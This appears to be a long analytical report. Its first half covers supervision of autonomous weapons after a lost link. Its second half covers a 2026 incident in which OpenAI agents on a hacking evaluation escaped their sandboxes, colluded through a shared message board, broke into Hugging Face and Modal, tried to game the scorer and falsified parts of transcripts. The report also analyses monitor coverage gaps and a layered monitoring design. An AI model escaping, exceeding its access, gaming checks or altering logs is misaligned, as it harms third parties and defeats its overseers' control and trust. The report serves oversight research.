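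The cable preserves live monitoring, while terminal guidance leaves a short gap at the end. If a drone flying at 25 metres a second loses contact 500 metres from its target, the gap lasts 20 seconds, during which a car could pull up beside the target. But an operator who needs five seconds to notice the car and steer away couldn't act in the last five seconds even with a perfect link, so jamming removes 15 seconds of useful supervision.

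A drone that searches for its own targets after losing contact is a much larger step, because it can go without human monitoring for as long as its battery lasts. Outside observers can't easily tell how often this happens in any war. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (Human Rights Watch, 2026), a joint statement by three campaign groups, refers to growing reports that armed forces are testing and deploying autonomous weapons. A News cautions that public information doesn't always show how much people were involved in a particular attack.

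### What the American directive requires

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It sorts weapons by who selects the target.

A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A drone sent against a column the operator has seen is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent to find any tank of a certain type is autonomous. Terminal guidance counts as semi-autonomous, as do "fire and forget" missiles that find their target after launch. The directive may not cover a drone that someone steers by cable all the way, because it exempts munitions that an operator guides by hand.

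An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operators must be able to "intervene and terminate engagements" before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon fails. This requirement is close to the inequality for a tolerable gap, which also requires intervention to come before the harm.

The directive's glossary lists "communications degradation" and "jamming" among the causes of failure. Under a literal reading, a weapon that keeps choosing targets after jamming has cut its only link does not qualify as operator-supervised. To qualify, it would need a second link that the same jamming can't cut, or it would have to stop by itself.

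Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must also approve them before the armed forces receive them. Operator-supervised weapons can skip this review if they attack only equipment and defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships against sudden or massed attacks, or if they protect uncrewed vehicles on operations. Weapons that don't qualify for this exemption face more scrutiny but aren't banned, so the directive gives makers of some defensive weapons a reason to keep a person in contact with the weapon. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when there is an urgent military need.

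### The clause on lost communications

The clause that dealt most directly with a broken link is no longer in force. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive required designers to ensure that, if communications were "degraded or lost", semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms would not select and engage targets that no person had already selected. The 2023 directive cancelled the 2012 version and does not repeat this clause.

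The change is smaller than it looks. The old clause was a condition for using the ordinary approval procedure, and a drone designed to start picking targets when it loses contact would have failed it in 2012. Under the current text, a semi-autonomous weapon avoids the senior review only if it has no mode in which it is "intended to function as an autonomous weapon system". The drone has such a mode, so it needs the review.

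The two versions differ more for accidents. A drone designed to fly home after losing contact might instead attack a truck that no one selected, because of a software error. The 2012 clause covered this case because it concerned how the weapon behaved after losing contact. The current category depends on what the designers intended, and they did not intend this attack. The general duty to make failures rare and limit their consequences still applies, but it is a less definite instruction to designers than the old clause.

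### Finish in time, stop or ask

The current directive deals with a lost link mainly by requiring a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. If jamming has cut its link, it can't get that input and must end the engagement.

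Keeping to a time limit is easy, because an onboard clock needs no outside signal. Keeping to an area is harder, because many weapons find their position from satellite signals, which an enemy can jam or imitate as well. Jamming may therefore be a common-cause failure, cutting off the supervisor and leaving the weapon without a reliable way to determine whether it is still inside the permitted area. A cautious designer would have the weapon stop when its position becomes too uncertain. The directive requires tests against adaptive adversaries using realistic countermeasures, which should reveal the problem, but it sets no limit on how uncertain the position may be.

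It also sets no limit on the time or the area, which only have to match the commander's intentions. An hour over a small valley and several days over a stretch of sea could both comply.

The directive does not require an unbroken link for every weapon, though some of its provisions come close. Operators must receive "transparent feedback on system status" and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The department's principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, call for the ability to deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour. But none of these provisions requires that operators be able to deactivate a weapon right up to impact. Such a requirement would exclude many of the fire-and-forget missiles the directive expressly allows. War on the Rocks points out that the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon.

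The glossary says designers must reduce unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It adds that this does not mean the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never attacking anything.

The directive requires a "monitoring regime" before a weapon enters service, but this means tracking changes in the weapon's environment, data and use that could cause failures. A programme office could do that with monthly reports. This is closer to the loose sense of "continuous" in American computer security than to a person watching a flight.

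Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the directive does not cover the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones, and urges the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit waivers. Transparency would be especially useful for lost links, because the directive's effect depends on what the reviewers accept as a fallback, and outsiders can't see that.

### What governments and the Red Cross want

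International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. *Towards Multilateral Policy on AWS* (2025), a report by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, draws on interviews with government representatives from every UN regional group. It found that states had made limited progress after more than a decade and were divided over how to define an autonomous weapon, what kind of regulation they want and how to get there.

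The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, has called since 2021 for limits on the targets of autonomous weapons and on the duration, area and scale of their use, with human supervision and timely deactivation. If a weapon is out of contact, only the weapon itself can end the attack in time, so the call for supervision and timely deactivation implies either a reliable link or an automatic stop.

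The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people, because such weapons might attack civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It would also restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Other targets can change status, as in the paper's example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and returns to ordinary service before the strike. A tank does not go back to civilian use in the same way. The proposal would therefore make a lost link less dangerous, because it rules out the targets whose status is most likely to change while nobody is watching.

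By early September 2026, 76 states supported negotiating a binding treaty, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). Seventy of them were members of the convention, about 55% of its membership. Austria, one of the group's most active members, told a preparatory meeting that people must always remain in control of autonomous weapons and that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. These remarks come from an automatic transcript of the meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

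Russia told the same meeting that existing law fully applies and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. Türkiye also opposes a binding treaty.

A ship defending itself against a salvo of missiles and a drone searching a desert for radars need different kinds of supervision, and a single rule might be too strict for one and too lax for the other. This is a serious argument for leaving the form of control open, but it doesn't show that a state may leave the tolerable gap unspecified. It is a reason to calculate a separate gap for each weapon, as launch operators do for each second of a flight. If every government chooses its own form of control and none publishes it, other states can't check that a weapon has any fallback at all.

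### The text of September 2026

A Group of Governmental Experts spent 30 days in formal meetings over three years drafting possible elements of an international instrument. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, without deciding whether the instrument should be binding.

Limits fixed before an attack had been part of the talks for some time. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the group's 2023 report called for limits on target types, duration and scope. The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), listed target types, duration, area and the number of engagements. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group, reports in its bulletin *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* that the chair asked at an earlier session whether people could exercise control indirectly, "for instance before the system autonomously selects and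 engages a target".

The adopted text requires human judgement and control to ensure compliance with the law, and specifies ways of exercising them. How much live supervision this requires is open to dispute. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, Türkiye said on the day of adoption that it understood the text to allow autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand, and that the references to control did not require "constant direct human control over the operation of a weapon system". This statement doesn't bind other states, but the group needed Türkiye's agreement for a consensus, and Türkiye gave it on this understanding.

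In the same transcript, the chair explains that under the definition a weapon counts as autonomous because of what it can do, regardless of its designers' purpose or its main function. A drone that an operator normally flies by radio, but that can choose targets when the signal fails, would therefore fall within the definition even if its maker regards this as an emergency mode. The test in the American directive is what a weapon is "intended" to do, so a maker could more easily argue that a dormant capability doesn't count.

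Late changes weakened the text. Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to widely supported provisions, according to Human Rights Watch, and the final version no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The ICRC had asked the group to keep these requirements. A commander who can't intervene after launch has to rely on predicting what the weapon will do, so the case for using limits in place of supervision depends heavily on predictability.

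The final version also omits references to design and development. A fallback state has to be built into a weapon, and a commander in the field can't add one.

Part of the idea survived in weaker form. According to the United Nations transcript *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair explained on 3 September that he had changed a requirement to ensure understanding of a weapon into one to ensure that it "can be understood", because understanding is difficult to ensure. After the adoption, he told the preparatory meeting that the measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects. That requirement gives a commander some basis for setting limits, but it does not oblige anyone to show by testing that the weapon stays within them.

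### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's members met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the text. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, and that the final negotiations ran past 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. Nearly 100 states wanted a binding treaty, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

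The members agreed on a two-year mandate. A group of experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol, according to A News. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The Secretary-General had wanted a treaty concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one, and pointed to a resolution in which 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument.

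Ukraine's forces depend on drones that the enemy jams, yet Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to a Ukrainian news report, LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). Experience of jamming apparently doesn't force a government to reject new rules, but the evidence is modest because Ukraine could support a protocol in principle and still oppose one that made its drones stop when they lost contact.

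The conference did not immediately change the requirements for a weapon whose link has failed. Until at least 2028, those requirements will depend on existing law and on national rules such as the American directive.

### Can limits fixed before launch replace live monitoring?

The best argument that autonomous weapons can lawfully operate without a link is a comparison with artillery. The law permits artillery even though nobody can call back a shell. The gunner exercises judgement before firing, by choosing the target, the time and the type of shell. An article in War on the Rocks makes a similar argument for autonomous weapons, and says the debate should emphasise the responsibility of the people who authorise force before deployment.

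The comparison is partly fair, but a shell typically lands within a minute or two, so the gunner's information has little time to go out of date. It also lands roughly where the gunner aimed. A loitering weapon, which circles over an area until it finds something that fits its target description, may attack an hour or more after anyone last saw the area, at a place no one chose. A cruise missile can also fly for an hour, but towards a target that a person picked. The case for limits therefore gets stronger as more time passes between the last human look and the strike, and as the weapon decides more in that time.

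The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. Most states have joined the protocol, but the United States and Türkiye have not. If a commander has no contact with the weapon, neither problem becomes apparent to her, so she can comply with the wording of the rule while the weapon makes an attack the rule was meant to prevent.

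### A loitering weapon out of contact

The following example, with invented figures, shows how much limits can achieve. An army wants to destroy air-defence radars in a rural district. A surveillance aircraft surveys a 10 km by 10 km area and detects no civilian traffic. The army then launches a loitering weapon that attacks only one type of radar vehicle. The weapon takes 20 minutes to arrive and may search for 60 minutes. Jamming cuts its link on the way.

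If the link had survived, an operator could have watched the weapon's camera feed. Suppose the final dive takes 40 seconds, and the operator needs 25 seconds to notice a civilian car near the radar, decide and call off the attack. The tolerable gap in monitoring is then 15 seconds, but jamming has opened one of up to an hour. Although limits set in advance cannot replace the operator's ability to spot the car, they can make it less likely that a car is there.

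Civilian vehicles enter the square once every ten hours on average. By the end of the search, 80 minutes have passed since the surveillance aircraft last observed the square, and the chance that at least one vehicle has entered in that time is about 12%.

Now the commander tightens the limits to a square 5 km on a side and a 15-minute search. The area is a quarter of the size, and traffic into it falls in proportion. The last look is at most 35 minutes old when the search ends. The chance that a vehicle has entered falls to about 1.4%. But the army now needs four weapons to search the whole district. The combined chance is then 5.7%, still less than half the original figure, because the searches are shorter.

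These are the chances that a vehicle enters the area. The chance of harm is lower, because the vehicle also has to be close to a radar when the weapon strikes.

The calculation assumes that traffic arrives at random, and in a war it often won't. An attack on the district may make families flee by car. If traffic increases tenfold, the chance for a single small square rises from 1.4% to about 14%, slightly worse than for the large square on a quiet day. The same fighting is also likely to bring jamming, so the weapon loses contact when the commander's last information is least reliable.

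Traffic is only one of the things that can change during the silence.

| Change while out of contact | Limit that helps | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| A bus that carried soldiers returns to civilian use | Only targets that are military by nature | The weapon mistakes the bus for a radar vehicle |
| A family stops beside the radar | Small area and short search | Nobody weighs the harm to them against the value of the radar |
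| The radar's crew surrenders | Short search | The vehicle still matches the target description |
| The army's own troops capture the radar | An area they can't reach before the search ends | They advance faster than planned |
| A ceasefire begins | Short search | An attack in the remaining minutes |
| Jamming corrupts the weapon's position | An automatic stop when the position is uncertain | The weapon doesn't detect the error |

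The limit on target types remains the most reliable as time passes, because a radar vehicle is still a radar vehicle an hour later. But it does not protect the family, the surrendering crew or the soldiers who have captured the radar. The length of the search matters in four of the six rows, yet the American directive leaves it entirely to the commander's intentions.

The commander could also have the time limit start when the weapon loses its link, just as a rocket's abort system can start a countdown when it loses tracking data. Suppose an operator confirms that the small square is clear, and the link then fails. If the weapon may choose targets for only ten more minutes, the chance that a vehicle enters in that time is 0.4% with normal traffic and about 4% during an evacuation. The enemy can still stop the attack, but only by jamming the link for the full ten minutes, and a powerful jammer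 that transmits for that long reveals its position. After the countdown, the weapon could still finish an attack on a target the operator had already chosen, much as the cancelled American clause allowed.

Such a countdown doesn't help a weapon that loses its link soon after launch, as in the main example, unless the commander is willing to let it turn back. A commander who expects jamming along the whole route will probably refuse. Then the argument for limits depends on where the weapon is used. Over open sea, or in a desert where a warship or a radar stands alone, civilians may be so rare that even an 80-minute gap adds little risk. In a populated district during an evacuation, no limits on area and duration could make up for the missing operator and still leave the weapon useful.

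Someone also has to check afterwards that the weapon kept to its limits. A weapon that explodes on impact usually destroys its own log, and jamming can prevent it from transmitting the log first. If a family dies beside the radar, investigators may be unable to tell whether the weapon malfunctioned and strayed outside its square or attacked inside it as the commander had allowed. Different people would be responsible in each case. Of the four requirements cut from the September text, traceability dealt with this problem.

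## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: an AI evaluation run without its monitors

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, left a detailed log of their actions, much of it in plain English. The log was on computers run by their developer, OpenAI, but nobody there read it in time.

### A hacking test in a sandbox

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a browser, that let it act as well as write. It takes an action, receives the result and chooses the next action, often for hours and without a person approving each step. Many models also write out their reasoning as they go. A person or another model can read this text, called the chain of thought, to see what the agent is trying to do.

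Developers measure a model's abilities with evaluations, which are sets of scored tasks. When a task involves running code, the model works in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep its actions from affecting anything outside.

The evaluation was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each one, the agent must use a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI explains in its August 2026 technical report that it ran the test without the filters that normally stop its models from hacking, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

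The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through an internal package service that could reach the internet. The agents used this service to get out of the sandboxes.

Some of the tasks may be impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for ways to cheat.

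### From the escape to the disclosure

The table follows OpenAI's chronology, in Coordinated Universal Time.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package service during training | An OpenAI team saw forbidden internet access at about this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package service | A security tool raised an alert; on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
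| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | OpenAI investigated, then rebuilt the service |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Reached the internet again | Nothing |
| 9 July, 08:30 | Ran code in a customer's application at Modal, a cloud company | Nothing |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server | Nothing at OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories | Nothing at OpenAI |
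| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Were attacking OpenAI's own research systems | A security tool alerted OpenAI |
| 19 July, 17:37 | | OpenAI began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its role |

Staff from two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's invitation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they used the package service as a message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

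Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden strings. They wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got the strings, and the investigators conclude that they attacked mainly to find out how the scoring worked.

### Who noticed first

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an intrusion run from start to finish by an autonomous AI system, which the company detected "largely with AI of our own". The company did not know whose system it was. According to Transformer's *AI’s warning shot has arrived*, Hugging Face had already reported the breach to law enforcement.

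The day after this disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on its research systems, and investigators then found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Both companies had been investigating the same attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

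The alert on 19 July came from a later attack on OpenAI's systems, and that attack had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. Without the alert, OpenAI might have taken longer to discover its role in the breach, although Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation and could perhaps have used it to trace the breach to OpenAI.

One competent review a day could have prevented every outside break-in in July 2026. The agents first reached the internet on 8 July, 32 hours before they first broke into an outside system, the application at Modal. On 19 July, OpenAI took five and a half hours to stop the evaluation after an alert. With the same response time, an alert almost 27 hours after the first internet access would still have allowed OpenAI to stop the evaluation before the Modal break-in. The actual alert came eleven and a half days after that first access.

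A company could not safely plan on having 27 hours, because another group of agents might move faster. The agents in this break-in gained high-level access to several groups of machines less than 13 hours after their first command on a Hugging Face server. On 19 July, the first steps to stop the evaluation came five and a half hours after the alert, which was already too slow. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a research cluster.

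### Why the monitors were off

Before July 2026, OpenAI used models to read agents' reasoning and flag signs of misconduct. These monitors covered most of the company's internal coding agents and many of its main training runs, but they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

The company said it had focused its monitoring on the use of coding agents rather than on research workloads. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, thezvi quotes the journalist Harry Booth, who wrote that models under evaluation run on a separate system "not monitored by default". On that account, ExploitGym would have been monitored only if someone had decided to monitor it.

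Such a default is understandable, because coding agents work on a company's real code, where a mistake does immediate damage, while a sandbox is supposed to make mistakes harmless. OpenAI also had to turn off the filters that block hacking, since they would have spoiled the measurement. But a monitor that only reads the agents' output could have run without changing the score.

A better objection to monitoring the test is that a monitor looking for hacking would raise constant alarms during a hacking test. It would have to distinguish attacks on the assigned target from attacks on anything else. That is harder than spotting a coding agent that starts hacking, but the boundary was fairly clear here because an agent with no permission to use the internet had no legitimate reason to be on another company's servers.

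Leaving a whole category of activity unmonitored can be much worse than missing the same amount at random. OpenAI later found that, on ExploitGym tasks, its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. If a laboratory monitors 95% of its agents' activity, and the other 5% is a hundred times as likely to produce a break-in, the unmonitored 5% accounts for 84% of the expected break-ins. This example is only illustrative, because the 95% is invented and OpenAI compared different settings for the same test, not coding and evaluation work.

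The gap was also silent, as in the Ohio control room in 2003, because monitors that weren't running sent no alerts.

### The warnings before 8 July

OpenAI's general security tools were running throughout, and people at the company had three chances to recognise the problem before the July escape.

In late May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool detected an agent probing the internal network. The staff who responded traced the probing to ExploitGym and discovered that agents were using the package service as a message board. They advised that the evaluation could continue. Their advice is easier to understand given that the agents were taking a hacking test, and probing a network is a normal part of hacking. But the test did not call for separate agents to communicate or to use a shared company service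 as a base.

The third chance came on 5 July, after the package service had failed. Responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They revoked credentials, blocked the flaw and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. The people leading the response did not know about the board or understand its importance, although on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

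OpenAI had fixed a flaw in its software, but the models still tended to look for another one. The research model had trained while agents could use the message board and reach the internet. OpenAI found that in one of the training runs used to produce the model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and that training sometimes rewarded this.

The company's two accounts, published on the same day, differ slightly on how much these warnings mattered. Some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" according to the technical report, but "should have" according to the shorter post.

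From 8 July the evidence was far more explicit. OpenAI controlled the server that stored the message board, and it also had the agents' chains of thought. One agent wrote, "We’re attacking third-party HF using leaked token", and added that this was arguably unauthorised. The agents were mostly trying to deceive the automatic scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to hide from human reviewers.

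### What the replay shows

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring and tested it on the recorded incident. In August it claimed that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI said in October that in a replay, the system sent an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

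If these figures are right, the agents' records contained enough evidence for an automatic monitor to recognise the problem in time and tell the escape from ordinary test activity. The replay therefore supports the view that the main failure was running the evaluation without monitoring, rather than the monitor's inability to detect the escape.

It is less clear which escape the 30 minutes were counted from. The first data was taken from Hugging Face more than 76 hours after the first internet access on 8 July, so an alert 30 minutes after that access would have come about 76 hours before the breach. "More than 30 hours" would be true but would understate the gap. The figure fits better with a second escape, late on 9 July, when an agent broke out of its sandbox and then got past the network controls. An alert at 10:30 that night would have come just over 30 hours before the breach, but 14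 hours after the break-in at Modal. If the 30 minutes were counted from the second escape, the replay doesn't show that the monitors would have protected everyone outside OpenAI.

The replay also tested the monitors on an incident that OpenAI had already studied closely. When the company reviewed old training runs, it used what it had learned from the investigation to improve its monitors' ability to detect this kind of behaviour. If the replay used the improved monitors, OpenAI tested them on the same incident it had used to tune them. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitors' designers had never seen.

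This incident was probably also easy to detect. More than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of its first message. Suppose a monitor recognises only 10% of agents that misbehave in this way, and each detection is independent. It would have a 99.5% chance of catching at least one of 50 agents, but only a 10% chance of catching an agent that worked alone. An agent that kept its plans out of its chain of thought would be even harder to detect.

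Altered records could cause another problem. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts, for example by making one command look like another. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Both could be true if the monitors use a different record from the transcripts, but the investigators did not check OpenAI's claim.

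A replay can't reproduce what people would have done, either. On 27 June, staff received a genuine alert, found its cause and let the evaluation run. OpenAI's new instructions might have changed that decision, because staff must now pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. But frequent false alarms could make staff less likely to follow that rule, and a replay of one real attack doesn't show how many there would have been.

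A live incident in September is better evidence on this point, because nobody knew in advance that it would happen and staff actually responded to it. During a training run, a model found a way from a closed environment to the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. However, this is only one case, and the company itself reported it. Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology site, notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the July replay, and that OpenAI's account of its monitors gives no numerical detection rates.

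### How independent was the investigation?

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, but its team accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The three investigators spent six days at the company over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original reasoning, which is unusually good access for outsiders.

OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven specific questions. The earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems were outside the scope. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators state that the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they mark in the text.

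Critics have argued that an investigation on these terms should not be called independent. The company under investigation chose what the investigators could examine, and it can decide whether to invite them back. By contrast, the NTSB investigated the Tempe crash under its own legal powers. Critics also objected that the investigators could not run experiments on the research model behind most of the attack and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, to analyse the transcripts.

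Wijk and colleagues acknowledge much of this. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so they delegated a great deal of the reading to "often-unreliable AI agents", and their data left out a small part of the activity. They also say they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They still stand by their conclusions.

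The message board and transcripts support those conclusions about the agents' behaviour well. The investigators did not examine how OpenAI detected the incident or what it planned to change, and they did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. OpenAI's own account is therefore almost the only source for why the monitors were off, the decision on 27 June and the result of the replay.

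## How much of an AI laboratory's agent activity is watched

In March 2026, four months before its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it monitored 99.9% of its internal coding traffic. That figure may well have been accurate, but it did not cover the hacking test the agents were taking when they broke in. The test could have gone entirely unmonitored without lowering the percentage.

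The monitor in March was a language model that read conversations after they had ended and graded any misconduct by type and severity. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of coding transcripts in five months. About 1,000 of them raised an alert of moderate severity, many because staff were testing the monitor, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level.

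Fewer than one transcript in 10,000 produced a moderate alert. Either the agents rarely misbehaved or the monitor missed much of what they did. The coverage figure doesn't show which, because a transcript counts as covered even if the monitor fails to detect misbehavior in it.

### Which traffic counts

METR and Redwood Research, whose staff investigated the break-in, also examined OpenAI's monitoring system. They estimated that 99.2% of coding-agent traffic before 21 July 2026 was eligible for monitoring. For the wider class of all internal agent traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5, the figure was only about 75% to 94%, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system*.

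The drop from 99.9% to 99.2% makes the uncovered part eight times as big, up from 0.1% to 0.8%. But the two figures may cover different months or define coding traffic differently, so they don't prove that coverage got worse.

The figure for all agents matters more than the figure for coding agents, because a company that published only the latter would be describing the most closely monitored part of its work. Suppose a laboratory's agents produce 1,000 transcripts, 600 from coding agents and 400 from other agents (an invented split). At the 99.2% rate for coding agents, 595 of the 600 coding transcripts are eligible for monitoring. If 75% of all transcripts are eligible, only 155 of the other 400 can be, or 39%. If 94% of all transcripts are eligible, 345 of the other 400 are, or 86%.

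Measured coverage also depends on whether one counts conversations or actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes agents that may work for hours, days or even weeks. If 999 short conversations had ten actions each and one long conversation had 9,990, a monitor that missed only the long one would cover 99.9% of the conversations but half of the actions. Long tasks also give an agent more opportunities to do something unwanted, so counting conversations is likely to make monitoring look more complete than it is.

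| Period (2026) | Share | Of what | What the share measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 99.9% | Internal coding traffic | Monitored |
| Before 21 July | 99.2% | Coding-agent traffic | Eligible for monitoring |
| Before 21 July | 75% to 94% | Internal agent traffic from models at least as powerful as GPT-5.5 | Eligible for monitoring |
| May to July | About 90% | Coding-agent traffic due for monitoring | Reviewed |
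| 29 October | "Every" | Training runs and evaluations of the most capable models | Monitored |
| 18 November | "Most" | Internal and external settings where frontier models are in use | Monitored |

### Eligible traffic and reviewed traffic

Eligible traffic is the traffic that the monitoring system is supposed to check, whether or not it does. The fourth row of the table shows the difference between eligible and reviewed traffic. METR and Redwood found that about 10% of OpenAI's eligible coding-agent traffic between May and July may have gone unreviewed.

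If 99.2% was eligible and 90% of that was reviewed, the monitor read about 89% of the coding traffic. If the wider class lost the same proportion, which nobody has shown, its reviewed share would be between 68% and 85%. The share of misconduct flagged also depends on the detection rate. At a hypothetical rate of 80%, the monitor would have flagged about 71% of the misconduct in coding traffic, where the headline figure was 99.9%.

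The evaluators also found ways agents could have avoided monitoring. OpenAI told them in October that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this. A week later, the company said instead that it had fixed most of the weaknesses and was still working on one.

These estimates describe the system on or before 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding it while the evaluators were on site.

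### The system of October 2026

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the expanded monitoring. For models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship, the monitoring covers every evaluation, every environment in which the model uses tools and every run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It also covers all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. For models less capable than Astra but more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, it covers most workloads.

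The system has four layers, starting with the cheapest. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains what each one does.

- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible, at the price of false alarms.
- Layer 1 is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and use of tools, looking for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test.
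- Layer 2 is an investigating agent. It can reconstruct the case from the available transcripts and run code in isolation to examine the evidence. A security investigator looks for cases that need intervention, and an alignment investigator for behaviour worth studying.
- Layer 3, for sensitive work, compares the transcripts with network logs and other outside records before it decides whether to alert a person.

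Later layers exist partly to keep the number of false alarms manageable for staff. Suppose agents produce a million transcripts a day, ten of them bad (all the figures here are invented). Layer 1 flags nine of the ten, along with 1% of the harmless ones, which makes about 10,000 false alarms. If layer 2 dismisses 99% of those and layer 3 dismisses 90% of the rest, about ten false alarms a day reach a person. But if each of these two layers also dismisses a tenth of the bad transcripts it receives, only about seven of the ten reach a person, two fewer than layer 1 flagged.

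OpenAI sends frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic directly to the reviewing model, without screening them with probes first. For other work, it is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, so it also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the traffic they clear.

That sample does little to stop any particular incident, because a bad transcript that the probes miss has a 95% chance of being left out of it. The sample is more useful for estimating how many bad transcripts the probes miss. If the reviewing model recognised every bad transcript it saw and found none in the sample, OpenAI could be 95% confident that the probes had missed fewer than 59. OpenAI could not set that limit without the sample.

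### When the checks run and who gets woken

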